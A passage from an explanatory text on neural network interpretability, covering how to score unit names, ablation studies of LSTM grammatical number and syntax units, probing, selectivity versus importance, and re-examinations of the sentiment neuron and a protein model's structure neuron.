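The name also implies a prediction that takes a few minutes to check. The unit's value at "potatoes" should be higher in "broccoli and potatoes" than in "a dog and potatoes". If both captions give the same value, the unit follows food in general and the more interesting name is wrong.

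### Scoring a name on every input

People often test a name by asking raters whether it describes the unit's strongest inputs. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) notes that this can't show whether the name fits inputs that activate the unit more weakly, or whether every input that fits the name activates the unit. The alternative is to label every input by whether it fits the name and compare those labels with all the unit's activations.

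In the passage with ten quotations, the name "opening quotation mark" fits all ten of the strongest inputs. But over all 1,000 characters, the cell's value has a correlation of only about 0.17 with whether a character is an opening quotation mark, compared with 0.98 for whether it is inside a quotation.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, worked out which scores can be used to detect a bad name. In one example, a neuron that responds to pets is tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The name "animal" fits all three pictures that activate the neuron, so it gets a perfect score if raters see only those. They call this score recall because they treat the name as a prediction of the neuron's activity. Precision, the share of inputs fitting the name that activate the neuron, is only 0.5 for "animal" but perfect for "dog", although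 "dog" excludes the cat.

They turned this into two tests. The missing-labels test removes a random half of a good name's labels, which makes the name too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the number of labels by adding random ones, which makes the name too broad. A useful score should fall in both cases. The table gives the percentage of units for which the score fell by more than 0.001, averaged over eight sets of units from image and language models.

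| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (strongest inputs only) | 98.7 | 0.0 |
| Precision | 45.7 | 99.8 |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 |
| Correlation, with half the sample from the strongest inputs | 87.8 | 60.3 |
| Correlation over all inputs | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| F1 | 93.7 | 99.8 |
| Overlap divided by union | 93.6 | 99.8 |

Adding wrong labels never lowered the score based on the strongest inputs alone. Accuracy fails mostly because many units are rarely active. If a unit is active for 10 of 100,000 characters, adding 10 wrong labels to the 10 correct ones lowers the accuracy from 1 to 0.9999. The 97 per cent rule for neurons in the capture-the-flag agent has the same weakness.

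Oikarinen and colleagues examined 18 scores, and five passed (correlation, F1, overlap divided by union, and two others). They regard passing as necessary but not sufficient, so they also compared the scores on neurons whose correct names they knew, such as those in the last layer of a classifier, where each neuron stands for one class. They measured how reliably each score ranked correct names above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation over all inputs did best, at 0.88, compared with 0.67 for recall and 0.66 for correlation on the sample weighted towards strong inputs.

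These networks were not recurrent, but the tests change only the labels, so scores that fail them are just as risky for an LSTM.

Oikarinen and colleagues stress that a name also needs testing on text that wasn't used to choose it. Random directions need to be named and tested in the same way. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites comparisons in which randomly fixed directions came close to learned ones on several automated scores. If a unit's name reaches a correlation of 0.6 on new text, that is good evidence that the name describes the unit, but hardly any evidence that the unit is special if names for random directions typically reach 0.55.

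## Testing units by removing them: the grammatical number units

If a unit's name predicts its activity on new text, we know what the unit responds to, but not whether the network uses the unit. Researchers test this by removing the unit and checking what the network gets wrong. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) tested every unit of an LSTM this way and found two that carry the grammatical number of a subject to its verb.

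### What an ablation can show

Suppose ablating a unit halves a network's accuracy on verbs with plural subjects and changes little else. The trained network then depends on that unit for those verbs, but the unit may not store the subject's number. It might hold open the forget gate of another unit that does, and removing either one would cause the same damage. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* calls this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. To identify the role, a researcher also has to look at the unit's activity, its gates and its outgoing weights.

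Setting a unit to zero isn't always a neutral way to remove it, and setting it to its average isn't always better. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that fixing units of image classifiers at their average did more damage than fixing them at zero. Those units can't be negative, and one possible explanation is that many are zero on most images. If a unit is 0 for nine images in ten and 10 for the tenth, its average is 1, so fixing it at 1 changes its value on every image, while fixing it at zero changes its value on only one in ten. An LSTM unit that is positive for plural subjects and equally negative for singular ones has an average of about zero, so the two methods are about the same. A cleaner test would take a sentence with a plural subject, give the unit the value it has in the same sentence with a singular subject,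 and check whether the predicted verb changes.

Removing any ten units may do some harm, so researchers who ablate several units at once need a comparison, usually a large number of random groups of the same size. If only 4 of 1,000 random groups do as much damage as the chosen group, the number of units removed is unlikely to explain the damage. When researchers ablate every unit one at a time, they can compare each unit's effect with all the others.

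Removing units one at a time can miss information that the network holds in two places. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* describes a case in mice, whose brains show preparatory activity before a planned movement. When experimenters briefly silenced the relevant area in one hemisphere, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced it in both hemispheres, the activity did not recover before the movement was due, so each side could evidently restore the other.

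Training can encourage such copies in artificial networks. Morcos and colleagues point out that copying information to other units can protect a network against dropout, a training method that switches off random units. A researcher who suspects copies can ablate units in pairs, but 1,300 units form 844,350 pairs.

### 1,300 ablations

An English verb in the present tense must agree with its subject, even when another noun comes between them. In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the plural noun "cars" is an attractor, a noun whose number could mislead the network. The network passes if it gives "greets" a higher probability than "greet" after "the boy near the cars".

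Lakretz and colleagues tested an LSTM that other researchers had trained to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. It has two layers of 650 units, and its training didn't single out agreement. They generated sentences from templates, with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns, and added a set of natural sentences. Then they fixed each unit at zero in turn and repeated the tests. (Whether they zeroed the cell state or the hidden value makes no difference here, because the rest of the network would receive zero either way.)

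Two units in the second layer, 776 and 988, stood out. The table gives the percentage of correct verbs, and a dash means that removing the unit lowered this by less than 10 percentage points.

| Sentences | Intact network | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
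| the boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
| the boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| the boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| natural sentences | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Units 776 and 988 were the only ones whose removal consistently brought accuracy on the sentences with attractors down to about chance. With 600 sentences, the standard error of an accuracy of 92 per cent is about 1.1 points, so sampling error can't explain a loss of 44 points, even if it is the largest loss from 1,300 ablations. Because 776 matters only for plural subjects and 988 only for singular ones, Lakretz and colleagues call them the plural unit and the singular unit. On very short sentences, such as "the boy greets the guy", no single ablation reduced accuracy much.

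Removing the singular unit had no large effect on the natural sentences. The unit may still matter in ordinary text, because severe damage to a rare construction can have little effect on the average. If one natural sentence in twenty had a singular subject followed by a plural attractor, a loss of 33 points on those sentences would lower the average by less than 2. A researcher who used only the natural set would have found the plural unit and probably missed the singular one.

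### One sentence through the gates

Ablation shows that the network needs unit 988 for singular subjects, and the unit's gates show how it works. The unit stores a singular subject as a negative number. In an idealised version, it would take these values on "the boy near the cars greets":

| Word just read | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Cell value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
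| near | 1 | 0.3 | −1 | −1.3 |
| the | 1 | 0 | any value | −1.3 |
| cars | 1 | 0 | any value | −1.3 |

At "boy", the forget gate clears the cell and the input gate lets the new value in. The input gate then closes, so "cars" can't overwrite the stored number. After "cars", the network has to predict the verb, so the output gate opens and the hidden value becomes $\tanh(-1.3) \approx -0.86$.

The unit's outgoing weights are negative for singular verb forms and positive for plural ones, so this negative value favours "greets". If the weights were −1 for "greets" and +1 for "greet", the unit would raise the score of "greets" by 0.86 and lower the score of "greet" by the same amount, multiplying the odds of "greets" over "greet" by about 5.6.

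Lakretz and colleagues averaged the real gate values over all their sentences, and both units followed this scheme closely, except that the input gate was still partly open at the word after the subject. They speculate that this helps with compound nouns such as "boy scouts", where the second noun carries the number. The partly open gate may also explain how the singular unit's cell value falls below −1 in the real network, because a single write to an empty cell can't take it that far.

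If the subject is plural, the singular unit's input gate stays closed, and in the idealised scheme its cell stays at zero. The plural unit behaves the same way when the subject is singular. Zero is therefore a fairly natural value for both units, and ablating the singular unit puts it in roughly the same state as a plural subject would. This explains why the damage is limited to one number.

### Units that follow the nearest noun

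Removing the singular unit doesn't make the network fail on "the boy near the car greets", so something else must supply the number. To find it, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the subject's number from the activity of all units except 776 and 988 at the subject. They then applied the same probe at later words in sentences where the two nouns differed in number.

The area under the curve (AUC) measures the probe's accuracy. It is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen plural-subject sentence a higher score than a randomly chosen singular-subject one, so guessing would score 0.5. The AUC stayed fairly high up to the second "the", then fell to about zero at the second noun. The probe was now reliably wrong because its output followed the number of "cars". The same kind of probe trained on either number unit alone remained accurate throughout.

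Lakretz and colleagues identified ten of these short-range units in the second layer. Each predicts the subject's number well when the subject appears, then switches at the next noun. Ablating all ten together reduced accuracy on the easier sentences significantly more than ablating 1,000 random groups of ten did (p < 0.01 for every type of sentence). This is partly expected, since the ten also have outgoing weights that separate singular from plural verbs, and most random units probably don't. But the comparison confirms that number is available from a group of units, even though ablating any one unit doesn't affect short sentences.

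When both nouns are singular, the short-range units happen to encode the right number, so removing the singular unit has little effect, but with a plural attractor they encode the wrong number. Lakretz and colleagues also observed informally that the two long-range units almost always encode the right number, even when the network chooses the wrong verb. The short-range units may be overriding them, but the researchers left this interaction for future work.

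### What controls the number units

The number units work only if their gates open and close at the right words, so some other part of the network must follow the structure of the sentence. Lakretz and colleagues looked for it with a regression on all units that predicts, at each word, how many phrases are still open. In "ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the count rises to 6 at "teachers" and drops to 2 at "are". Such counts tend to grow with a word's position, so the team chose 4,033 words for which the two were unrelated. In new sentences, the regression explained 85 per cent of the variation in the count, and a small set of "syntax units" had unusually large weights.

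One of these, unit 1150, was easy to interpret. Its activity rises from the subject until the verb and then drops abruptly, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes between them. It also has exceptionally strong connections to the gates of both number units. The table shows how many standard deviations each connection lies from the average incoming connection, after adjusting for how active the sending units are.

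| Connection from unit 1150 | To the forget gate | To the input gate |
|---|---|---|
| Plural unit (776) | 8.1 | −16.2 |
| Singular unit (988) | 11.2 | −7.2 |

While unit 1150 is positive, it pushes the number units' forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, as they must be to store a number. When it turns negative at the end of the dependency, it pushes the gates the other way, and the units can take in a new number.

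The evidence that the network uses unit 1150 like this is weaker than the evidence for the number units. Ablating it alone did not have an exceptional effect, so other inputs may keep the gates working without it. When Lakretz and colleagues ablated all the syntax units together, accuracy fell significantly more than for random groups of the same size in four of five tests with an intervening noun (p-values from below 0.001 to 0.034). The fifth result was borderline (p = 0.052). Only the strongest result would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for five tests.

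The activity of the other syntax units was hard to interpret, and they showed no clear connection to the number units. They may track different aspects of structure or something else entirely. Most of the units the search found therefore remain unexplained, and the interpretation of the readable one, unit 1150, rests mainly on its weights. Clamping unit 1150 at a negative value in the middle of "the boy near the cars" would test that interpretation directly. If it controls the gates, the number units should then lose the stored number of "boy".

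### The same search in twenty Italian networks

A result from one network might be an accident of its random starting weights. Lakretz and colleagues say they replicated their main findings with other starting weights and training settings, but they give no figures. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) give figures for Italian in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, using 20 LSTMs of the same size that differed only in their random starting weights.

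For each network, the researchers ranked all 1,300 units by how much performance dropped when each was ablated alone, then removed the top one, the top two, and so on up to ten. On sentences with a plural subject followed by a singular noun, average performance fell to chance after two units were removed, and every network fell to chance after fewer than four. In 19 of the 20 networks, the most important unit stored the subject's number in much the same way as the English units do. In seven of those networks, a single unit stored both singular and plural, one as a positive value and the other as a negative one.

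Removing more units lowered average performance to about 0.1, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Rather than guessing, the networks now predicted the singular verb in most cases, so they seem to have a singular default that the long-range units normally override. The ranking could still miss a pair of duplicate units, but any duplicates here were evidently not enough to maintain performance.

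Italian adjectives also agree in gender with the subject, and the same procedure found units that carry gender information. After three ablations, average performance with a noun of the opposite gender between subject and adjective was 0.56 for masculine subjects and 0.52 for feminine ones, with no sign here of a default gender.

These results are good evidence that LSTMs of this kind regularly develop such units. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the gates make this more likely because each gate acts directly on a single unit, the same reason given earlier for why separate units might be convenient. They did not test this explanation by training networks without gates.

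### A code that changes, and a default

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied the same English LSTM in *Under the Hood*, a year before the number units became known, using probes that read a whole layer at once. They trained a separate probe at each word between the subject and the verb, then tested each one at all the other words. If the network stored number in one fixed way, a probe trained at any word should work at the others.

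The probes trained at the subject and at the verb worked poorly at other words, while those trained at the words in between worked at one another's positions. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that the network represents number in at least two ways, a short-lived "surface" form around the subject and a stable "deep" form afterwards. This fits the later findings fairly well, since the short-range units could account for much of the surface form, and units 776 and 988 for much of the deep one. But a probe with 650 weights may rely on two units or two hundred, so its accuracy can't show how many units carry the deep form.

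The two studies disagree more about where errors begin. In sentences where the network chose the wrong verb, Giulianelli and colleagues' probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any attractor had appeared. Lakretz and colleagues found that long-range units held the correct number even when the network chose the wrong verb. This may be because the subject is obvious in constructed sentences like "The boy near the cars" but can be hard to identify in natural ones.

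Giulianelli and colleagues also changed the network's activations slightly just after the subject, so that the probe's prediction moved towards the correct number, then let the network continue. Accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent on natural sentences, and from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent on versions with random words of the same type. This suggests that the network uses the directions the probes found. The first gain is less impressive than it looks, because it amounts to only three of the 41 natural sentences. The second amounts to 18 sentences out of 369.

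Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, give another account of how the same network handles the same template sentences. Their method splits every activation into a part that comes from a chosen source, such as the subject, and a part that comes from everything else. They can then test which verb the network would prefer from one part alone. The constants in this table are the fixed numbers $b$ in the LSTM's equations, which don't depend on the text.

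| Subject, other noun | Full network | Subject only | Constants only | Without constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| singular, singular | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 72.7 |
| singular, plural | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| plural, singular | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| plural, plural | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 | 99.8 |

The constants alone almost always favour the singular, whatever the subject. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the network defaults to the singular and needs evidence from the subject to choose a plural verb. Yet the plural forms of these verbs were more than five times as common in the training text.

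A network can have both a default number and a pair of number units. Removing the plural unit lowered accuracy by about 21 points even when both nouns were plural, while removing the singular unit lowered it by less than 10 when both were singular. A singular default would produce this difference, because the network would need evidence only for plural verbs. One exception is that the loss for two plural nouns was under 10 points when an adverb came before the verb. When a plural attractor such as "cars" follows a singular subject, the default isn't enough, and the network needs the singular unit to predict a singular verb.

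Jumelet and colleagues' method divides the network's sums according to a chosen rule, without removing any part of the network. They report that using another rule for the constants changed their numbers but not their conclusions. The Italian ablations also support the idea of a default, which is more convincing because two different methods support it.

### Two subjects at once

If the network has only one store for long-range number, it should fail when it has to hold two numbers at once. The Italian study tested this with sentences such as "the son that the girl near the fathers loves avoids". The network has to carry the number of "son" to "avoids" while also carrying the number of "girl" past "fathers" to "loves". The long-range units should already be occupied by the number of "son" when the network reads "girl".

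The prediction held. When the two subjects differed in number, the network did worse than chance on the inner verb, usually giving it the number of the outer subject. It did well on the outer verb, although that verb is further from its subject. When no noun separated the inner subject from its verb ("the son that the girl loves avoids"), the network made fewer errors on the inner verb and stayed above chance, presumably because the short-range units could help. When the first verb came before the second subject, so that the network had to remember only one number at a time, it made almost no errors.

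This is evidence against a second store of grammatical number elsewhere in the network, a possibility that a successful ablation can't rule out. A second store that worked independently should have preserved agreement on the inner verb, but agreement there failed.

Lakretz and colleagues then gave 61 Italian-speaking students the same types of sentence, one word at a time, and asked them to spot mistakes. Like the network, the students missed more number errors on the inner verb than on the outer one when the two subjects differed in number. Unlike the network, they stayed above chance on the hardest sentences, though only just (p = 0.028), and placing a noun before the inner verb did not make the effect of differing subjects significantly larger. People may have a similar but less severe limit, or they may find nested sentences hard for different reasons, so the similarity in errors is very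 weak evidence that human brains have number units.

### Are selective units more important?

The number units are both selective and important to the network, but the two properties don't always go together. Morcos and colleagues compared them in networks that classify images. For each unit, they took its average activity $\mu_{\max}$ on the class that activates it most and its average activity $\mu_{-\max}$ on all other classes, and computed

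$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5, and a unit that responds only to cats scores 1. They then ablated each unit and measured how much the network's overall error grew.

Selective units were no more important than the others. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In larger networks trained on a set of small colour photographs it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Selective units were also no more important in a network trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. Morcos and colleagues concluded that selective units may not be necessary for a network to perform well.

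Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall error is a poor measure of a unit's importance. They removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 per cent for youth hostels and 15 per cent for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on one class by 50 points, but a loss of that size in one of 365 equal classes lowers the average by only 0.14 points. Averaging may also explain why removing the singular unit has only a small effect on natural sentences.

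Zhou and colleagues found that removing a more selective unit caused a larger drop in accuracy in the class it affected most. They also confirmed the earlier result for overall accuracy. The two studies' measurements therefore agree, and the dispute is about what "important" should mean. The damage to single classes is the better measure for someone who wants to know what a particular unit does.

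The largest loss in any class needs careful interpretation because it is the worst of 365. Suppose an ablation randomly changed 5 per cent of all answers from right to wrong and another 5 per cent from wrong to right. With 200 test images per class, the worst class would still lose about 7 points. Losses of 23 or 50 points are well beyond this, but a loss just over 10, which Zhou and colleagues treat as significant, is less clear. Selection also affects their test of groups, in which removing the five most damaging units for a class reduced its accuracy by 28 per cent and removing random units had almost no effect. Because the five units were chosen for the damage caused by removing them, part of the difference comes from selection.

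*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), also by Leavitt and Morcos, adds two findings from earlier ablation studies. Removing a unit sometimes hurts performance on a class other than the one it is selective for, and gains in other classes can cancel the loss. In the studies of language networks that the paper cites, removing units selective for linguistic features did more harm than removing less selective ones, but removing a well-known "sentiment neuron" did hardly any harm.

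Leavitt and Morcos propose a sharper test. If a network relies on units selective for a feature, ablating them should hurt performance on inputs that contain the feature, and more selective units should cause more damage. If the network relies on a feature spread across many units, removing the best direction should do more damage than removing any one unit. The number units pass much of the first part, because ablating one hurts performance only on sentences whose subject has the number it encodes. Lakretz and colleagues report no comparison with removing a direction, so some combination of units may carry the plural more completely than unit 776 does.

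## The sentiment neuron and its re-examination

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) reported that one unit of a recurrent network predicted a review's sentiment almost as well as all the units together. This was surprising because a review's sentiment depends on many words, some of them misleading, whereas a single word usually determines whether a subject is singular or plural. Two years later, other researchers deleted this "sentiment neuron" from a classifier, and its performance barely dropped. The two results are compatible, and neither shows how much the network itself uses the neuron.

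### A sparse classifier finds the unit

The network is a multiplicative LSTM, a variant in which the current character also changes how the old hidden state feeds into the gates and the candidate. Each unit still has its own gates. Radford and colleagues trained a single layer of 4,096 units for a month to predict the next byte (usually one character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without using sentiment labels.

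To classify a new review, they ran the network to the end of the text and took the tanh of all 4,096 cell values. A logistic regression then predicted the review's label from these numbers. They fitted its weights by minimising

$$\text{error}(w) + \lambda \sum_k |w_k|$$

where the second term, called an L1 penalty, pushes most weights to exactly zero.

The L1 penalty favours single units. Suppose the classifier uses a direction of length 1. If that direction is one unit, its weight is 1, so the absolute weights and their squares both sum to 1. If the direction is spread equally over 100 units, each weight is 0.1, so the squares still sum to 1 but the absolute weights sum to 10. A penalty on squares would therefore be the same for both directions, while the L1 penalty is ten times larger for the one spread over 100 units.

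OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the blog post that announced the result, says the researchers noticed that the classifier used surprisingly few units, then found one that was highly predictive by itself. An L1 penalty can't make a unit predictive, but it can hide other predictive units. If two units carry nearly the same signal, the classifier gains little by using both and may give one of them no weight.

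On a standard collection of IMDB film reviews, a threshold on the neuron classified 92.30 per cent of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier with all 4,096 units. The difference is about 145 of the 25,000 test reviews. Chance can't explain how closely the neuron matches the labels, because with 25,000 separate observations the best of 4,096 unrelated units would typically have a correlation of only about 0.02 with them.

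Radford and colleagues took the small difference to suggest that almost all the information the network keeps about sentiment is in this one number, but the comparison shows only that the other units add little once the classifier has the neuron. They would add just as little if they held a complete second copy of its information.

### Inside a review

The paper also shows six reviews coloured by the neuron's value at each character. Radford and colleagues picked them at random from a set of 100 "high contrast" reviews, but don't explain how they chose the 100. The pictures therefore show how the neuron behaves when its value changes clearly, which may not be typical. This selection matters less than for the quotation cell, because the accuracy figure covers the whole test set. But that figure uses only the neuron's value at the end of each review, so it can't show whether the neuron follows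 changes of tone within the review.

In the blog post *Sentiment Neuron*, Chada (2017) tested the released network on Yelp reviews of businesses and examined some of its failures. In one review, the neuron's value was positive during the opening sarcasm and correctly turned negative at the complaints, but the reviewer ended by praising a different restaurant. In another, it stayed positive throughout despite obvious complaints. Overall, the neuron still worked very well. Classifying a review as positive whenever the neuron's value was above zero gave an accuracy of about 93.67 per cent, without fitting even a threshold. Chada's best linear classifier, trained on the whole dataset, reached 94.86 per cent.

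Chada and OpenAI both saw the neuron's value change most at the ends of sentences. In one sentence complaining that most of something "got lost in the film", the value falls after "lost" and falls further at the end, even though "in the film" expresses no opinion.

### Holding the neuron at plus or minus one

Radford and colleagues also generated reviews with the neuron fixed at +1 or −1 at every step, and they print five random samples for each value. The samples at +1 are all favourable, and one begins "Best hammock ever!" The samples at −1 are mixed. Three of the five include praise, such as "Great little item" and "great product but no seller", though one of these three praises the fit of a cover and then ends "Very disappointed". Radford and colleagues suggest that the samples at −1 may be mixed because the training data contained more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star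 ones.

The same imbalance makes the favourable samples weak evidence, because a network trained on mostly favourable reviews would probably write favourable ones without any interference. The five negative samples are therefore the main evidence for the neuron's influence. Radford and colleagues don't report how often raters recognised the intended sentiment, or what happens when they fix a different unit.

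Chada repeated the experiment with awkward openings. When he fixed the neuron at a positive value and gave the network the opening "I can't", it produced "I can't wait to try the other flavors". Some of his other samples didn't match the sentiment he had set. He also fixed unit 801 at −1, got a text that called something "the greatest movie ever", and suspected that this unit was also related to sentiment. A single enthusiastic text is very weak evidence for this, because the network was trained mostly on enthusiastic reviews.

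Still, the negative samples make it quite likely that the neuron affects the text the network generates, which no classifier can show. They don't show how much the network normally depends on it. An LSTM's hidden value never quite reaches 1 or −1, so holding a unit there for a whole review influences the network much more strongly than the unit normally would.

A more informative test would be to fix the neuron at its average value while the network reads real reviews, then measure how much worse the network's predictions become. They should worsen most where the next character depends on sentiment. For example, "It was terr" is more likely to continue as "terrific" in a favourable review and as "terrible" in an unfavourable one. Neither Radford and colleagues nor their critics report this experiment.

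### Deleting the neuron from the classifier

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, trained classifiers on the released network's final cell values, with and without the sentiment neuron. They used four sets of reviews. The Stanford treebank and Rotten Tomatoes sets contain short extracts from film reviews, the customer review set contains short product reviews, and the IMDB reviews are about ten times longer. The table gives the percentage of test reviews classified correctly.

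| Units in the classifier | Stanford treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| The neuron alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Deleting the neuron raised accuracy on the Stanford treebank by 0.11 points, or about two sentences in a test set of fewer than 2,000. Donnelly and Roegiest say that the neuron seems to hinder the classifier, but so small a gain is better described as no difference. They also deleted each of the other units in turn. The best deletion raised accuracy to 92.15 per cent, about seven more correct sentences, which is unimpressive for the best of some 4,000 attempts.

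Some other units performed about as well as the sentiment neuron when a classifier was trained on one unit at a time. This is direct evidence against the idea that sentiment has its own unit, although the paper shows the result only in a plot and doesn't give the number of such units.

Donnelly and Roegiest then trained 1,000 classifiers, each on 100 randomly chosen units. Most were more accurate than the neuron alone, whose accuracy fell in the lower tail of the distribution. Only about 24 of the 1,000 groups would contain the neuron, so its presence doesn't explain the result. The other units evidently carry a great deal of information about sentiment.

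Comparing one unit with a hundred is uneven, however, because a classifier can combine a hundred weak signals. Suppose each unit's values are normally distributed, with slightly different averages for positive and negative reviews, and the units vary independently. A hundred units that are each right only 55 per cent of the time can together reach about 88.5 per cent, the neuron's score on the Stanford treebank. Real units are correlated, so each would have to be right somewhat more often than this. But a random group can still beat the neuron even if no unit in it recognisably tracks sentiment.

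Another of their experiments is hard to interpret because they don't specify whether they ranked the classifier weights by absolute value or by signed value. They deleted units one after another, from the highest weight to the lowest, and found that about 100 remaining units still matched the neuron. If they ranked by absolute value, this would be striking, because the remaining units would be the ones the classifier used least. If they ranked by signed value, the remaining units would have the most negative weights, which makes them strong indicators of an unfavourable review.

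### What the deletion leaves open

Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron from the classifier's input only after the network had processed the text, so the neuron worked normally during processing. The result shows that the classifier can do without the neuron, but not that the network can. The experiment also did not test whether the network uses the neuron when it generates text.

The sentiment information in the other units may have come from the neuron. If the neuron turns negative halfway through a review, hundreds of units that receive its hidden value may shift in response, and a classifier can then read the sentiment from them. A researcher could test this by holding the neuron at its average value throughout the run, then training a classifier on the remaining units. If accuracy stayed at 91.77 per cent on IMDB, the other units would have an independent source of sentiment information,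 but a sharp fall would suggest that they get most of it from the neuron.

The IMDB results suggest that the neuron and the other units carry much the same information. The neuron alone classifies 91.46 per cent of reviews correctly, and the other 4,095 units classify 91.77 per cent correctly. Two independent, normally distributed signals of this strength would together reach about 97 per cent, but the full classifier reaches only 92.28 per cent, so the two sources must fail on many of the same reviews. One may duplicate the other's information, or both may lack information that the network failed to extract from the text.

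### One word at the end

Donnelly and Roegiest also added a single word, "Wonderful" or "Terrible", to the end of every test review.

| Added to each review | Stanford treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| "Wonderful" | 52.17 | 57.22 | 77.06 | 91.16 |
| "Terrible" | 72.16 | 59.52 | 48.01 | 90.69 |

On the Stanford treebank, adding "Wonderful" lowered the classifier's accuracy almost to chance. Adding one word made little difference on the long IMDB reviews, but adding it ten times lowered accuracy to 50.30 per cent for the positive word and 53.17 per cent for the negative one. The problem comes largely from using only the last state. When Donnelly and Roegiest averaged each unit's cell value over the whole review, accuracy on the Stanford treebank stayed at about 89 per cent with either word. Without added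 words, however, averaging was generally a little less accurate on short reviews than using the last state.

These classifiers used all 4,096 units, so the collapse doesn't measure the neuron alone. But it fits Radford and colleagues' description of the neuron as a running estimate of local sentiment. The tone of the current passage is more useful for predicting the next character than a verdict on the whole review, and if the latest word is "Wonderful", the current tone has arguably become positive. The label also becomes less certain. A review that calls a film dull and then ends with "Wonderful" may be sarcastic, but it isn't obvious that a unit that tracks tone should stay negative.

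### Which claims hold up

Prediction is by far the best supported of the four claims people make when they say a unit tracks a property. The neuron predicts sentiment on thousands of reviews, in four datasets besides Yelp, and, with a threshold of zero, on a kind of review the network had not seen in training. "The tone of the latest passage" describes what it tracks better than "the verdict of the review", since the end of a text usually reveals both.

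There is much less evidence that the neuron is selective for sentiment. A unit that predicts sentiment with 92 per cent accuracy can also respond to the type of product, the length of the review or how emphatic the writer is. Nobody in these studies measured how much of the neuron's variation is unexplained by sentiment, or tested it on reviews that have the same tone but differ in other ways. The praise for a competing restaurant at least suggests that the neuron doesn't distinguish what the reviewer is praising.

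Clamping the sentiment neuron pushes generated text towards the expected sentiment. This supports the claim that the network uses the neuron, but it doesn't measure how much, and the network might predict real reviews nearly as well without it. Leavitt and Morcos list the sentiment neuron among units whose removal did hardly any harm. That may be true of classifiers, but it doesn't establish how much the network itself relies on the neuron.

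Units other than the sentiment neuron hold enough information to classify reviews about as accurately as the full set, whether or not they derived it from that neuron. Radford and colleagues' claim about a single number is therefore wrong if it means that the rest of the state contains hardly any information about sentiment. It is still remarkable that one coordinate out of 4,096, with no weights to fit, comes so close to the accuracy of the best linear classifier.

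### The same neuron with the opposite sign

Researchers at NVIDIA also trained this kind of network on the Amazon reviews and published the code as *sentiment discovery* (2017). They noted that training sometimes produces a neuron that is high for positive reviews and sometimes one that is high for negative reviews. Donnelly and Roegiest trained their own network too, and it had a strongly predictive neuron with the opposite sign to OpenAI's.

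One would expect this from the symmetry of an LSTM. The neuron's position also varies. OpenAI's is number 2,388, while the strongest in NVIDIA's example is number 1,285. None of these runs seems to have spread sentiment across many units with no single strong one.

The single unit was somewhat less dominant in NVIDIA's example. On the Stanford treebank, a classifier using 107 units was 91.27 per cent accurate, while one using only the best unit was 86.71 per cent accurate. This 4.6-point gap is larger than the 3.2 points Donnelly and Roegiest found with OpenAI's network, though the two groups fitted their classifiers differently.

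The reproductions rule out an accident of one training run, but they all use the same architecture, size and training text, so they can't show which of these matters. Radford and colleagues offer two explanations. Sentiment may be especially useful for predicting reviews, and the gates may encourage the network to put it on one axis. To test these separately, someone would have to train a gated network on text where sentiment matters less, and a network without such gates on the same reviews. OpenAI expected the phenomenon to be general among certain large networks trained to predict the next element of a sequence.

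### Helices and sheets

A network trained on proteins partly tests this expectation. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and stretches of it often coil into a helix or line up side by side in a flat sheet. In *Unified rational protein engineering with sequence-only deep representation learning*, Alley, Khimulya and colleagues (2019) trained UniRep, a multiplicative LSTM with 1,900 units, to predict the next amino acid in about 24 million sequences. The training data did not include the proteins' shapes.

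They then correlated the units with known structures and found one neuron that distinguished helices from sheets. It had a correlation of 0.33 with helices and −0.35 with sheets.

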